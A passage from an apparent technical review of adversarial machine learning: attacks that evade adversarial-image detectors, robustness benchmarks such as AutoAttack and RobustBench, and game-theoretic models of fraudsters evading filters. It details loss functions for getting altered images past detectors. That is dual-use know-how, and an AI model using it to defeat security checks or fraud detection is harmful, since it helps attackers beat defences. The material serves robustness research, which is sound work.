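| Resemblance to clean logits | 0–2.2% | 0–1.6% |

All three attacks fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time, so counting only wrong labels would have shown no difference between them. With the last loss, the detectors flagged altered images less often than clean ones.

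Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on the imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them. When the attacker added this detector's score to the loss, the rate fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector still caught only 2.9% of the images made to evade it. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot serve to detect altered images, but their evidence comes from one ordinary network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that matching the logits of another class is hard on a network trained to resist altered images, but does not settle how well the noise test would work on such a network.

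### When extra confidence becomes a signal

In the PDF study, lowering a file's score could never reduce its chance of passing, because the file only had to score below a threshold. This no longer holds if a detector also flags unusual scores. Suppose clean images nearly always have a lead between 3 and 15, and the detector flags anything outside that range. An attacker who is unsure of the exact limits should aim for the middle of the range, to leave a margin on both sides. The high-confidence attack on Android apps similarly stopped within the middle half of legitimate apps' scores.

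In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) designed a detector that runs two checks. It flags an image if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if an ordinary attack needs too many steps to change the label. Clean images usually pass both checks, because random noise doesn't change their label but a few steps of an attack do. An attacker who makes an image stable under noise tends to push it so deep into the wrong class that it fails the second check.

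Yu and colleagues also avoided complete certainty in their simulated attack on the noise check, because excessive certainty made the altered image more sensitive to noise and easier to detect. Their attacker instead aims for the original image's probabilities, with those of the true and target classes swapped.

They reported a worst-case detection rate of 49% on ImageNet against attackers who knew the whole detector, with a false alarm rate of 20%. According to *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a later attack broke this detector by searching for a suitable image between the clean image and the altered one. The two checks had reduced the range of images that would work for the attacker, but some remained.

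### How a detector enters the objective

In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first attacked the classifier as if no detector existed. Even against this attack, six of the ten were significantly less effective than previously believed, because the original tests had used weaker attacks. For example, one detector that examines the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of images from simple attacks. It caught only 81% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, while flagging 28% of clean images.

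Good results against an attacker who ignores the detector proved little. A separate neural network trained to recognise altered digits was 98% accurate in that test, yet an attacker who took it into account evaded it every time. For this attack, Carlini and Wagner treated the alarm as an additional class. If the classifier has N classes with logits Zᵢ, the alarm gets the logit

Z_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max Zᵢ(x)

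As long as the highest ordinary logit is positive, the alarm has the highest logit exactly when D(x) > 0. Any image that this combined classifier labels t therefore also avoids the alarm, so the attacker can use the ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss. The average Euclidean change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

The same construction worked badly on a detector that uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The detector runs the image through many such thinned networks and raises an alarm if their predictions vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images altered by attacking the combined classifier. The variation is calculated from probabilities, which caused the same trouble with gradients as in the earlier comparison of loss functions. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the alarm class and averaged the usual loss over several thinned networks. If all of them confidently predict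 t, their predictions hardly vary, so the objective needs no explicit term for the detector. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, which shows that the 60% detection rate overstated the detector's robustness.

The dropout detector did force the attack to make larger changes to the images. The average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

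Another detector uses the network's last hidden layer to estimate how densely clean images of the predicted class are packed around an image. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density, which resembles the mimicry term in the PDF attack. But their penalty falls to zero once the altered image is more typical than half of the training images, so the attacker gains nothing by making it any more typical. The attack succeeded on MNIST with an average change of 3.81, which people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the detector was useless even against an attacker unaware of it, because 80% of altered images scored as more typical than their originals.

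An attacker who includes the defence in the objective can succeed with a smaller change to the input. If a defender blurs every image before classifying it, an attacker who doesn't know this can compensate by fooling the classifier with extra margin, but needs about three times as large a change. An attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as the network's first layer and attack the combined network. In Carlini and Wagner's test, this required no larger change than attacking the undefended network.

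Extra confidence still helped when the attacker could not inspect the detector. In a test on MNIST with two detectors trained on different halves of the data, images built to evade the first detector by a small margin also evaded the second 84% of the time. Images built with a high margin did so 98% of the time, but required a 28% larger change. So whether more confidence helps or harms the attacker depends on what the detector measures.

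### A weighted sum or two constraints

The most common way to write the joint goal is to add the two losses. Let a(x′) be the highest other logit minus the target's, so that the label is t when a is negative. The attacker minimises

a(x′) + λ · D(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ B

with λ setting the importance of the detector. Suppose the budget allows three altered images:

| Image | a | D | Outcome |
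|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −6 | No alarm, but not the target label |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | Target label and no alarm |
| C | −8 | 2 | Target label, but an alarm |

Only B succeeds, but it doesn't have the lowest total for any value of λ. C has the lowest total when λ is below about 1.06, and A does when λ is above that. In the sum, a large surplus on one condition can make up for failure on the other, but the attacker's real utility is zero unless both conditions hold.

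Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses part of its budget on a condition it has already met. Setting each term to zero once its condition holds would solve the problem in the example, because B would total 0 and the others would total more. But the terms still need a weight while both conditions are unmet, and the right weight may change during the search.

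Bryniarski and colleagues instead treat the wrong label and the absence of an alarm as separate constraints. Each step of their attack changes the image to fool the classifier if the image lacks the target label, and to evade the detector if it has it. The two aims often conflict, so a second version tries to choose steps that improve one without disturbing the other. They tested the second version on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the first version on three of them. The table gives the share of attacks that got a chosen wrong label without an alarm, at a false alarm rate of 5% and with each pixel value changed by at most 1% of the range. Where they ran both versions, it shows the better result.

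| What the detector examines | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to weak spots planted in training | 2% | 100% |
| Activity in the classifier's inner layers | At most 13% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a network that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 93% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

When each pixel value could change by at most about 3%, the new attack succeeded every time on all four detectors. It was compared with the attacks that the detectors' designers had used, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum, so the results don't isolate the effect of separate constraints. The result for the last detector is also less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a simpler final stage. Neither version of the attack was always better. On the detector that examines inner layers, simple alternation succeeded 83% of the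 time and the version designed to avoid conflicts only 37%.

Defenders can also train against the joint objective. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) frames this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the loss and the defender adjusts the detector's parameters to lower it.

### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier than labeling altered images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a system with a detector labels a clean image x correctly and, for each altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. The system can then be turned into a classifier that labels every version within ε/2 correctly, without using an alarm.

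Given an altered image within ε/2 of x, we keep the system's label if the system accepts the image. Otherwise, we search within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the system accepts, and use that image's label. The search always succeeds because x itself is in range and the system accepts it. Any image found is within ε of x, since the two distances add up to at most ε. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the label is right.

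Conversely, a defender with a classifier that is right everywhere within ε/2 can build a detector for distance ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. With unlimited computing time, the option to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the distance a defender can cover. Both constructions need a search that is impractical on a neural network, so the theorem does not provide a usable defence.

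Tramèr uses his construction to check published claims about detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against Euclidean changes of up to 2.9, counting alarms on altered images as correct. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Tramèr thinks the designers more likely used attacks that were too weak than made a breakthrough without noticing, since most had not adapted their attacks to the detector. He also doubts that unlimited computing time would allow much better classifiers, though it remains possible. The evidence suggests that the amount of training data limits robustness, and his construction needs no extra data.

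A claim can pass this check and still be false. The noise test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two exceptions. Its reported results looked plausible because they implied an accuracy of at least 66% at a distance where the best classifier reached 79%. Yet attacks that imitated clean logits had already reduced the test's detection rate to almost nothing.

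## Robustness tests: when crossing the boundary is enough

In a robustness test, a researcher plays the attacker to find out whether any input within a budget ε gets the wrong label. Designers of detectors usually run these attacks themselves, and they only need to know whether a mislabelled image exists. Tramèr suspected that designers had made implausible claims because their test attacks were too weak.

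### One error settles the question

For an input x that the model labels correctly, the tester's utility is

u(x′) = 1 if x′ gets the wrong label and d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The test estimates robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which no x′ has a utility of 1. A wrong class that leads by 0.001 lowers robust accuracy as much as one that leads by 20.

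The other attackers needed a margin because something could change between their calculation and the real decision, such as the threshold, the model or the camera angle. The tester has the model and can run the finished image through it, after rounding the pixel values if necessary. If the label is wrong, the model has made an error on that image, even if a slight change would correct it.

A failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one, so the accuracy that remains under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. For some models, a mathematical proof supplies a lower limit. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST network whose designers had proved an accuracy of at least 93.32% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of its range. Its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, so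 its robust accuracy lies between the two figures.

Margin matters again when a defence adds a random component to the classifier. The same image can then get different labels in different runs, so the tester has to average over runs. Croce and Hein considered a minimum-norm attack called FAB unsuitable for such defences, because it returns images on or very near the boundary, where a small variation in the classifier is likely to restore the right label. One classifier kept an accuracy of 63% under FAB, against 12% under a maximum-confidence attack. Croce and Hein take this as confirmation, but the randomness in that classifier had little influence, so FAB may have failed there for another reason.

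### A loss at one budget or a distance for every image

Robustness tests use two families of attack. Fixed-budget attacks follow the maximum-confidence form. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the attacker's goal as the worst-case loss:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here y is the true class and L is the loss used to train the network, normally cross-entropy. They wanted this quantity for training as well as testing. In adversarial training, projected gradient descent searches for the altered image with the highest loss, and the network's parameters are then adjusted to lower the loss on that image. Training uses the size of the loss, which influences how far the parameters move, whereas testing needs only the final label to calculate the robust accuracy at ε.

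Minimum-norm attacks report the smallest successful change they found for each image. Suppose four correctly labelled images have smallest successful changes of 1, 2, 3 and 6. A minimum-norm attack that finds these values gives the robust accuracy at every budget in one run:

| Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% |
| From 1 to just below 2 | 75% |
| From 2 to just below 3 | 50% |
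| From 3 to just below 6 | 25% |
| 6 or more | 0% |

A fixed-budget attack at ε = 2.5 finds errors on two of the four images, an error rate of 50%. It doesn't show whether the other two would fail at 2.6 or only at 6.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that researchers usually reduce minimum-norm results to a mean or median distance, which can't be compared directly with a success rate at a fixed budget. The median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. The full curve of success rate against budget, which Biggio and Roli had preferred to averages, avoids this problem.

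### A loss that hides errors

The tester's utility is 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient, and both families need a surrogate loss. A poorly chosen surrogate can make a vulnerable model look robust. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the true class. Maximising it makes the true class as improbable as possible, which is a different goal from making the model output a wrong label when there are more than two classes.

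Suppose a network has ten classes and the attacker can reach two altered images. In the first, the true class has a probability of 0.30 and the other nine have about 0.08 each. In the second, the true class has 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.50. Cross-entropy is 1.20 for the first image and 0.80 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it chooses the first, which the network still labels correctly, and misses the error even with a perfect search. An attacker who instead maximised the best wrong logit minus the true one would choose the second image, because this difference is positive exactly when the label is wrong.

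A more common failure comes from the gradient. For cross-entropy, with Zᵢ as the logit of class i, it is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇Z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇Zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

If the network is almost certain of the true class, 1 − p_y and every pᵢ are close to zero, so the whole gradient is too. If the true class's logit exceeds that of a single competitor by 40, for example, the competitor's probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Single-precision arithmetic, which most neural networks use, rounds p_y = 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so the computed loss and the first term of the gradient both become exactly 0.

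The second term stays nonzero for a while, but the factor of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ makes the step too small to change any pixel. An attack that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can still change the image, but in a distorted direction, because it no longer accounts for the true class's logit. Once the lead reaches about 100, the competitor's probability also rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. It returns an image close to its starting point, the label stays correct, and the tester counts the image as robust. The neural network in the 2013 PDF study produced the same kind of false result.

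Defensive distillation had caused the same trouble by enlarging the logits. Croce and Hein showed that shrinking the logits reversed the effect in another published defence for CIFAR-10. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and projected gradient descent on cross-entropy was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant before the attack, the gradient returned and measured accuracy under attack fell sharply, although the division did not change the label the classifier gave to any image.

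### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The logit difference of Carlini and Wagner avoids the trouble with probabilities, but its gradient still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle hide it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide by a second difference of logits:

DLR(x′, y) = −(Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Z₍₁₎ is the highest logit for the altered image and Z₍₃₎ is the third highest. The attacker maximises this loss, called the difference-of-logits ratio. It lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier labels the image correctly and is positive when the classifier labels it wrongly.

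If a defender multiplies every logit by a positive constant a, the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by a, which cancels. If the defender adds a constant to every logit, the constant cancels within each difference. Neither change alters the loss as a function of the image, so the gradient stays the same.

If the logits are 40 for the true class, 0 for the runner-up and −10 for the third class, the loss is −40/50 = −0.8. Dividing the logits by 100 gives 0.4, 0 and −0.1, and the loss is still −0.8. If a step of the attack changes the original logits to 38, 2 and −10, the loss rises to −36/48 = −0.75, so the attacker can see progress. Cross-entropy would round to zero both before and after that step.

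The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second would defeat the purpose. As long as the label was correct, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did. A similar problem arises if the attacker wants a particular class t that happens to rank third. For that goal, Croce and Hein use

−(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2)

They compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist changes of limited size per pixel, using their own version of projected gradient descent. The attack reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the plain logit difference and 48.5% with the new ratio. On individual models, the plain difference left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the ratio did, and never more than 5 points lower. For models trained to resist changes of limited Euclidean size, the choice of loss made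 little difference.

The ratio corrects only for the scale of the logits. If a defence makes the logits change erratically with the image, their gradients are a poor guide for the attack under any of these losses.

### Four attacks combined

Croce and Hein also changed how the search sets its step size. Ordinary projected gradient descent uses a fixed step size, and in their tests its loss levelled off after a few iterations for most step sizes. Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size itself, so the tester sets only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of 2ε. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far.

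AutoAttack combines two versions of this search with two older attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, aiming for any wrong class.
- Auto-PGD on the logit ratio, aiming for nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine classes in turn.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve its loss. It uses the model's scores but not its gradients, and sends up to 5,000 queries per image.

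Any wrong label would satisfy the tester, but attacks that aimed for specific wrong labels often worked better. On one CIFAR-10 model, the logit-ratio attack reduced accuracy to 48% when it accepted any wrong class and to 36% when it targeted nine classes in turn. The targeted version used nine runs and the other used five, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference. On MNIST, accepting any wrong class usually worked better.

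An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Each attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, so combining their successes can only bring the estimate closer to the truth. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five CIFAR-10 models, with each pixel value changed by at most about 3% of its range. The first model is the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, and defence A is the model whose logits Croce and Hein had divided.

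| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Defence A | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Defence B | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| Defence C | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Defence D | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

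Testing defence C with cross-entropy alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89.5% for a network that has none. On defence D, FAB failed on every image and random search did best, which suggests that the gradients were misleading.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without random components. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence fell from a claimed 64% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that used much more computation and restarted its search 180 times. Croce and Hein also tested nine classifiers with random components. All nine had lower accuracy than claimed, seven of them by more than 10 points.

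On 20 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, FAB and the logit-ratio attack gave accuracies within one point of each other, although FAB minimises distance and the logit-ratio attack maximises a loss within a fixed budget. The cross-entropy and logit-ratio attacks share the same budget and search method, but their accuracies differed by more than 10 points on seven of these models. This second comparison is confounded because the logit-ratio attack made nine runs and the cross-entropy attack only one. Still, for a tester who needs only a misclassification, the surrogate loss seems to have mattered more than the choice between distance and confidence.

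### Fitting the objective to the defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, but a fixed set of objectives can't anticipate every defence. For example, attackers defeated the noise test for altered images by aiming for ordinary logits instead of the highest confidence. That attack comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences. The designers of all 13 had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence.

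Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to design the objective around the part of the defence that stops attacks, and to keep it as simple as possible. They also want the loss to be consistent with the goal, so that an image with a higher loss is a better attack. Cross-entropy fails this requirement in the ten-class example, and a weighted sum of classifier and detector losses can fail it too. Adding a term for every component of a defence may therefore weaken a test if the terms conflict or have different scales.

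After a failed attack, the tester has to decide whether the model is robust or the search broke down. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic checks for a breakdown:

- The gradient is zero or unavailable.
- The model's prediction for the same image changes from run to run.
- The search passed through a mislabelled image but returned a later one with the right label.
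- The loss was still improving when the search stopped.
- The attack fooled the surrogate it was built on but not the defended model.
- The attack fails even without a budget.

The last check works because an attacker with no limit on changes to the image can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so any working attack should succeed on every image. Passing all six checks doesn't prove that a model is robust, but failing one gives the tester something specific to fix. If the gradient is zero, for example, the tester can switch to a loss based on logits, and if the loss is still improving, more iterations may be enough.

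### How good are the attacks?

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, tested the attacks instead of the classifiers. It compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The software kept the best altered image found during the search, so an attack that had succeeded still got credit if its last image failed.

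They rank attacks by optimality, which compares each attack's curve of accuracy against budget with the best curve known:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A_best)

Here ρ is the accuracy without an attack and A is the area under the attack's curve. A_best is the area under a combined curve that uses the smallest change any attack found for each image, and ε₀ is the budget at which that curve reaches zero. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

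For the four images with smallest changes of 1, 2, 3 and 6, ε₀ is 6. The area under the best curve is 3, the average of the four changes. If another attack finds changes of 1, 2.5, 4 and 8, the last counts as 6 because it exceeds ε₀. The area is then 3.375, and the optimality is (6 − 3.375)/(6 − 3) = 0.875.

Both families of attack score well only by finding small changes, so this ranking gives no credit for extra confidence. The area is an average distance, so Biggio and Roli's objection to such averages applies here too. If all the attacks miss a nearby error, the best known curve is too high, which makes every attack look better than it is.

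No attack reached 100% optimality. On CIFAR-10, the σ-zero attack scored 98.4% when the aim was to change as few pixel values as possible, and the version of Auto-PGD that tries several target classes scored 97.6% when the limit applied to the largest change to any value. For Euclidean distance, the minimum-norm attack DDN and Auto-PGD tied at 92.9%. To compare Auto-PGD with minimum-norm attacks, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which it still succeeded. A good fixed-budget attack can thus also serve as a minimum-norm attack, but this takes more computation.

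Implementations of the same attack differed widely. When the attacker minimised the sum of absolute pixel changes on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD's optimality was 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in another library. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to a default setting in the second library, which started each search from five random points instead of one. The extra starts used up the permitted passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. The low score therefore partly reflects the benchmark's computing limit, and the same code might find more errors at one fixed budget.

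Another gap, between two versions of Auto-PGD, may come from the choice of utility. On ImageNet, a library version reached 95.9% optimality for Euclidean distance and 97% for the largest pixel change, while the original code reached 36.2% and 39.1%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and the library version used the logit ratio. Cinà and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing only the loss, and the two versions performed about equally on CIFAR-10 for these distances.

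Some attacks didn't work. An attack in one library fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on only 38% to 43% of images, even with no limit on how much it could change them, which fails the last of the six checks. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the benchmark, warns that a model certified with a weak attack may still be easy to fool. This matters legally because the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

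### Robust accuracy in 2026

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of defended image classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The table lists the leading models in the May 2026 version. The budget is the most that each pixel value can change, as a fraction of its range, except in the Euclidean row.

| Images | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Date of the model |
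|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean | 95.54% | 84.97% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 2023 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | December 2023 |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same tables has an accuracy of 94.78% without an attack and zero under attack. The 2018 network of Madry and colleagues kept 44% at a budget of 8/255, and the best result rose by about 30 points over the next six years. It seems not to have improved since, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 model as the leader on CIFAR-10. That paper left FAB out of its tests because the attack was much less effective than the others on the models it examined.

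RobustBench generally accepts a defence only if its gradients are not zero everywhere, it contains no randomness and it doesn't run an optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules exclude many of the cases in which a standard objective would give the tester a misleading result.

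The RobustBench leaderboard, by Croce and colleagues, has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For the model MixedNUTS, the figures are 70.08% and 69.71%. The choice of column can change the ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses AutoAttack results and names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. RobustBench lists the same network second, at 73.10%, presumably because a stronger attack found more errors.

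Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate.

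## Fraud detection and content filters: attackers with their own gains and losses

A robustness test counts every wrong label equally, but a fraudster gains only from errors that lead to a payment. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) gives the example of sellers on an online marketplace who want the site's classifier to rate their goods as better or more expensive than they are, never as worse or cheaper. When the classifier underrates a good item, a seller who alters the photo to raise its rating can even help the site by correcting the error.

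A defender who knows what attackers want can stop guarding against errors that no attacker would find worth causing, but it is dangerous to guess their goals wrong.

### Expecting the filter to change

Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer and the filter's owner separate utilities, but their spammer never reacted to the new filter. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, model an attacker who looks one move ahead. The attacker first chooses a change T and applies it to all malicious items. The owner sees the altered items and re-tunes the classifier to minimise the cost of its errors. Knowing that this will happen, the attacker chooses T to maximise

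W(T) = average over malicious items of [g(T, x) if the re-tuned classifier passes x, and 0 otherwise]

Here x is the altered item and g(T, x) is the profit from it, which falls as the change grows.

One example is malware that sends spam from infected computers, with an alarm for any computer that sends too many e-mails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 19 clean computers for every infected one, and that the owner loses 10 for each missed infection and 5 for each false alarm. If infected computers send 50 e-mails a day, a threshold of 50 catches them, along with the 4% of clean computers that send that many. The owner then loses 3.8 to false alarms per infected computer, which is less than the 10 lost by missing the infection. If infected computers send only 20 e-mails a day, a threshold of 20 would also flag 12% of clean computers. The owner would then lose 11.4 to false alarms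 per infected computer, and does better to let the infected computers through.

If the current threshold is 100 e-mails a day, an attacker who considers only the present filter sends 99 and gets caught after the next re-tuning, while one who anticipates the re-tuning sends about 20. The second attacker can still send that many because the owner is reluctant to raise false alarms by lowering the threshold further. The same reluctance limited how far the owner of a PDF detector could tighten its threshold.

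Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues then varied how much profit an attacker loses by changing an item. In a simulation with one feature, legitimate items had an average value of 5 and malicious ones an average of 1, and the attacker could multiply the malicious values by any constant. An unaltered item that passed earned a profit of 1. An altered item earned

g = max(1 − a · |x − x₀|, 0)

where x₀ is the original value and a is the penalty per unit of change. Before any attack, the classifier made errors on only 0.22% of items. Without a penalty, the attacker could get a significant proportion of malicious items through, even though the owner re-tuned the classifier after seeing the change.

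At a = 0.2, moving an item from 1 to 5 reduces its profit from 1 to 0.2. The attacker's best gain was close to zero from this point on, but the classifier's error rate was only beginning to fall sharply. An owner who looked only at the error rate would have thought the attack was still succeeding.

This gives the owner a way to choose features. A feature that separates the two classes perfectly today is of little use if attackers can change it without losing much. For example, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest that a lender worried about false claims of home ownership can ask for proof, which raises the penalty for lying, and rerun the model to predict the effect. Their model assumes that both sides know each other's utilities and that the owner re-tunes the classifier but never switches to another type.

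### Random thresholds

In that game, the owner always sees the attack before responding. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game in which neither side sees the other's choice first. The attacker chooses an action v, such as the size of a claim, and the owner chooses a classifier. The attacker's utility is

U_A = R(v) − c_d if the classifier flags v, and R(v) if it does not

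R(v) is the reward, which the attacker keeps even if caught, and c_d is the cost of being caught, such as the loss of an account that could have served for more fraud. The owner's utility is

U_D = −U_A − [(1 − p)/p] · c_fa · (share of legitimate users flagged)

where p is the share of users who are attackers and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm.

The following numbers are invented. An online shop pays refund claims at once and checks them later. A fraudster can claim any of five amounts. If the shop closes the account, the fraudster loses future fraud worth 400. There are 100 honest customers for every fraudster, and flagging an honest customer costs the shop 20.

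If the shop always flags claims of 400 or more and the fraudster knows it, the fraudster claims 300. The shop now catches nobody and still annoys the 13% of honest customers with larger claims, so it would save money by dropping the threshold. But then the fraudster would claim 500 and the shop would want a threshold again, so no fixed threshold is stable.

In the Nash equilibrium, the shop chooses at random among three rules. It flags claims of 400 or more with probability 25%, only claims of 500 with probability 25%, and no claims with probability 50%.

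| Claim | Share of honest claims | Chance of a flag | Fraudster's expected utility | How often the fraudster chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 100 | Never |
| 200 | 25% | 0 | 200 | Never |
| 300 | 12% | 0 | 300 | 35% |
| 400 | 8% | 25% | 300 | 40% |
| 500 | 5% | 50% | 300 | 25% |

Each additional 100 claimed raises the chance of a flag by 25 percentage points, which costs the fraudster exactly 100 on average. The fraudster therefore can't do better than the largest claim that is always safe. Claiming just under the threshold was clearly the best choice when it was fixed, but a random threshold has no exact cutoff to stay under, and the risk of a flag grows with the claim.

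The fraudster's probabilities keep the shop indifferent too. Flagging an amount pays off only if fraudsters choose it often enough to make up for the false alarms. For amounts that the shop sometimes flags, Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the fraudster must choose v with probability

[(1 − p)/p] · (c_fa/c_d) · (share of honest users who choose v)

In the example, this is five times the honest share, which comes to 40% for claims of 400 and 25% for claims of 500. The fraudster imitates honest customers only among the most profitable claims.

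The random rule costs the shop 390 per fraudster, of which 300 goes to the fraudster and 90 to false alarms. The best fixed threshold costs 500 if the fraudster knows it. The advantage depends on keeping the current draw secret, since a fraudster who learned it could again claim the largest safe amount. The random rule may also treat two honest customers with identical claims differently.

Here the owner creates the attacker's uncertainty about the threshold and chooses its distribution, whereas the uncertain-threshold example for PDF detectors assumed that uncertainty. Dritsoula and colleagues also prove that the owner loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward. With five possible claims, this leaves six classifiers to consider instead of 32. If the classifier uses several features, the owner should rank combinations of features by what they would earn the attacker.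 Logistic regression, by contrast, fixes the shape of its boundary regardless of the attacker's goal.

The result depends on detection coming late. Dritsoula and colleagues say their model suits malicious apps and fake news, whose makers have already profited by the time someone catches them. It does not suit a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone sees it, and for the same reason it would not suit a bank that stops a payment before the money leaves. The model also applies the same penalty for being caught to every action, whereas a fine for tax fraud usually grows with the amount.

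### Simulating an attacker with unknown goals

Both games require the owner to know the attacker's utility. Naveiro and colleagues' probabilistic spam filter doesn't need this knowledge because it simulates many possible spammers. The approach, called adversarial risk analysis, also suits fraud detection. Naveiro and colleagues mention fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to several smaller ones. A bank that sees three payments of 300 therefore has to estimate how likely a fraudster is to split one payment of 900.

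Each simulated fraudster chooses the attack a that maximises

(1 − P) · u(success, a) + P · u(caught, a)

where P is the fraudster's own estimate of the chance of being caught. Suppose success is worth 900, getting caught costs 200, and splitting the payment costs 100. A fraudster who expects a 70% chance of being caught with one payment and 30% with three has an expected utility of 130 for one payment and 470 for three, and splits. Another who expects 40% and 35% has 460 and 415, and does not.

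Suppose a single payment of 900 makes up 10% of original frauds and three payments of 300 make up 1%. If 60% of the simulated fraudsters split the single payment into three, and fraudsters leave the three payments as they are, the bank adds 60% of 10% to the original 1%. The probability of seeing three payments of 300 under fraud then rises from 1% to 7%. A bank that claimed to know the fraudster's utility would have to replace the 60% with 0% or 100%, giving 1% or 11%.

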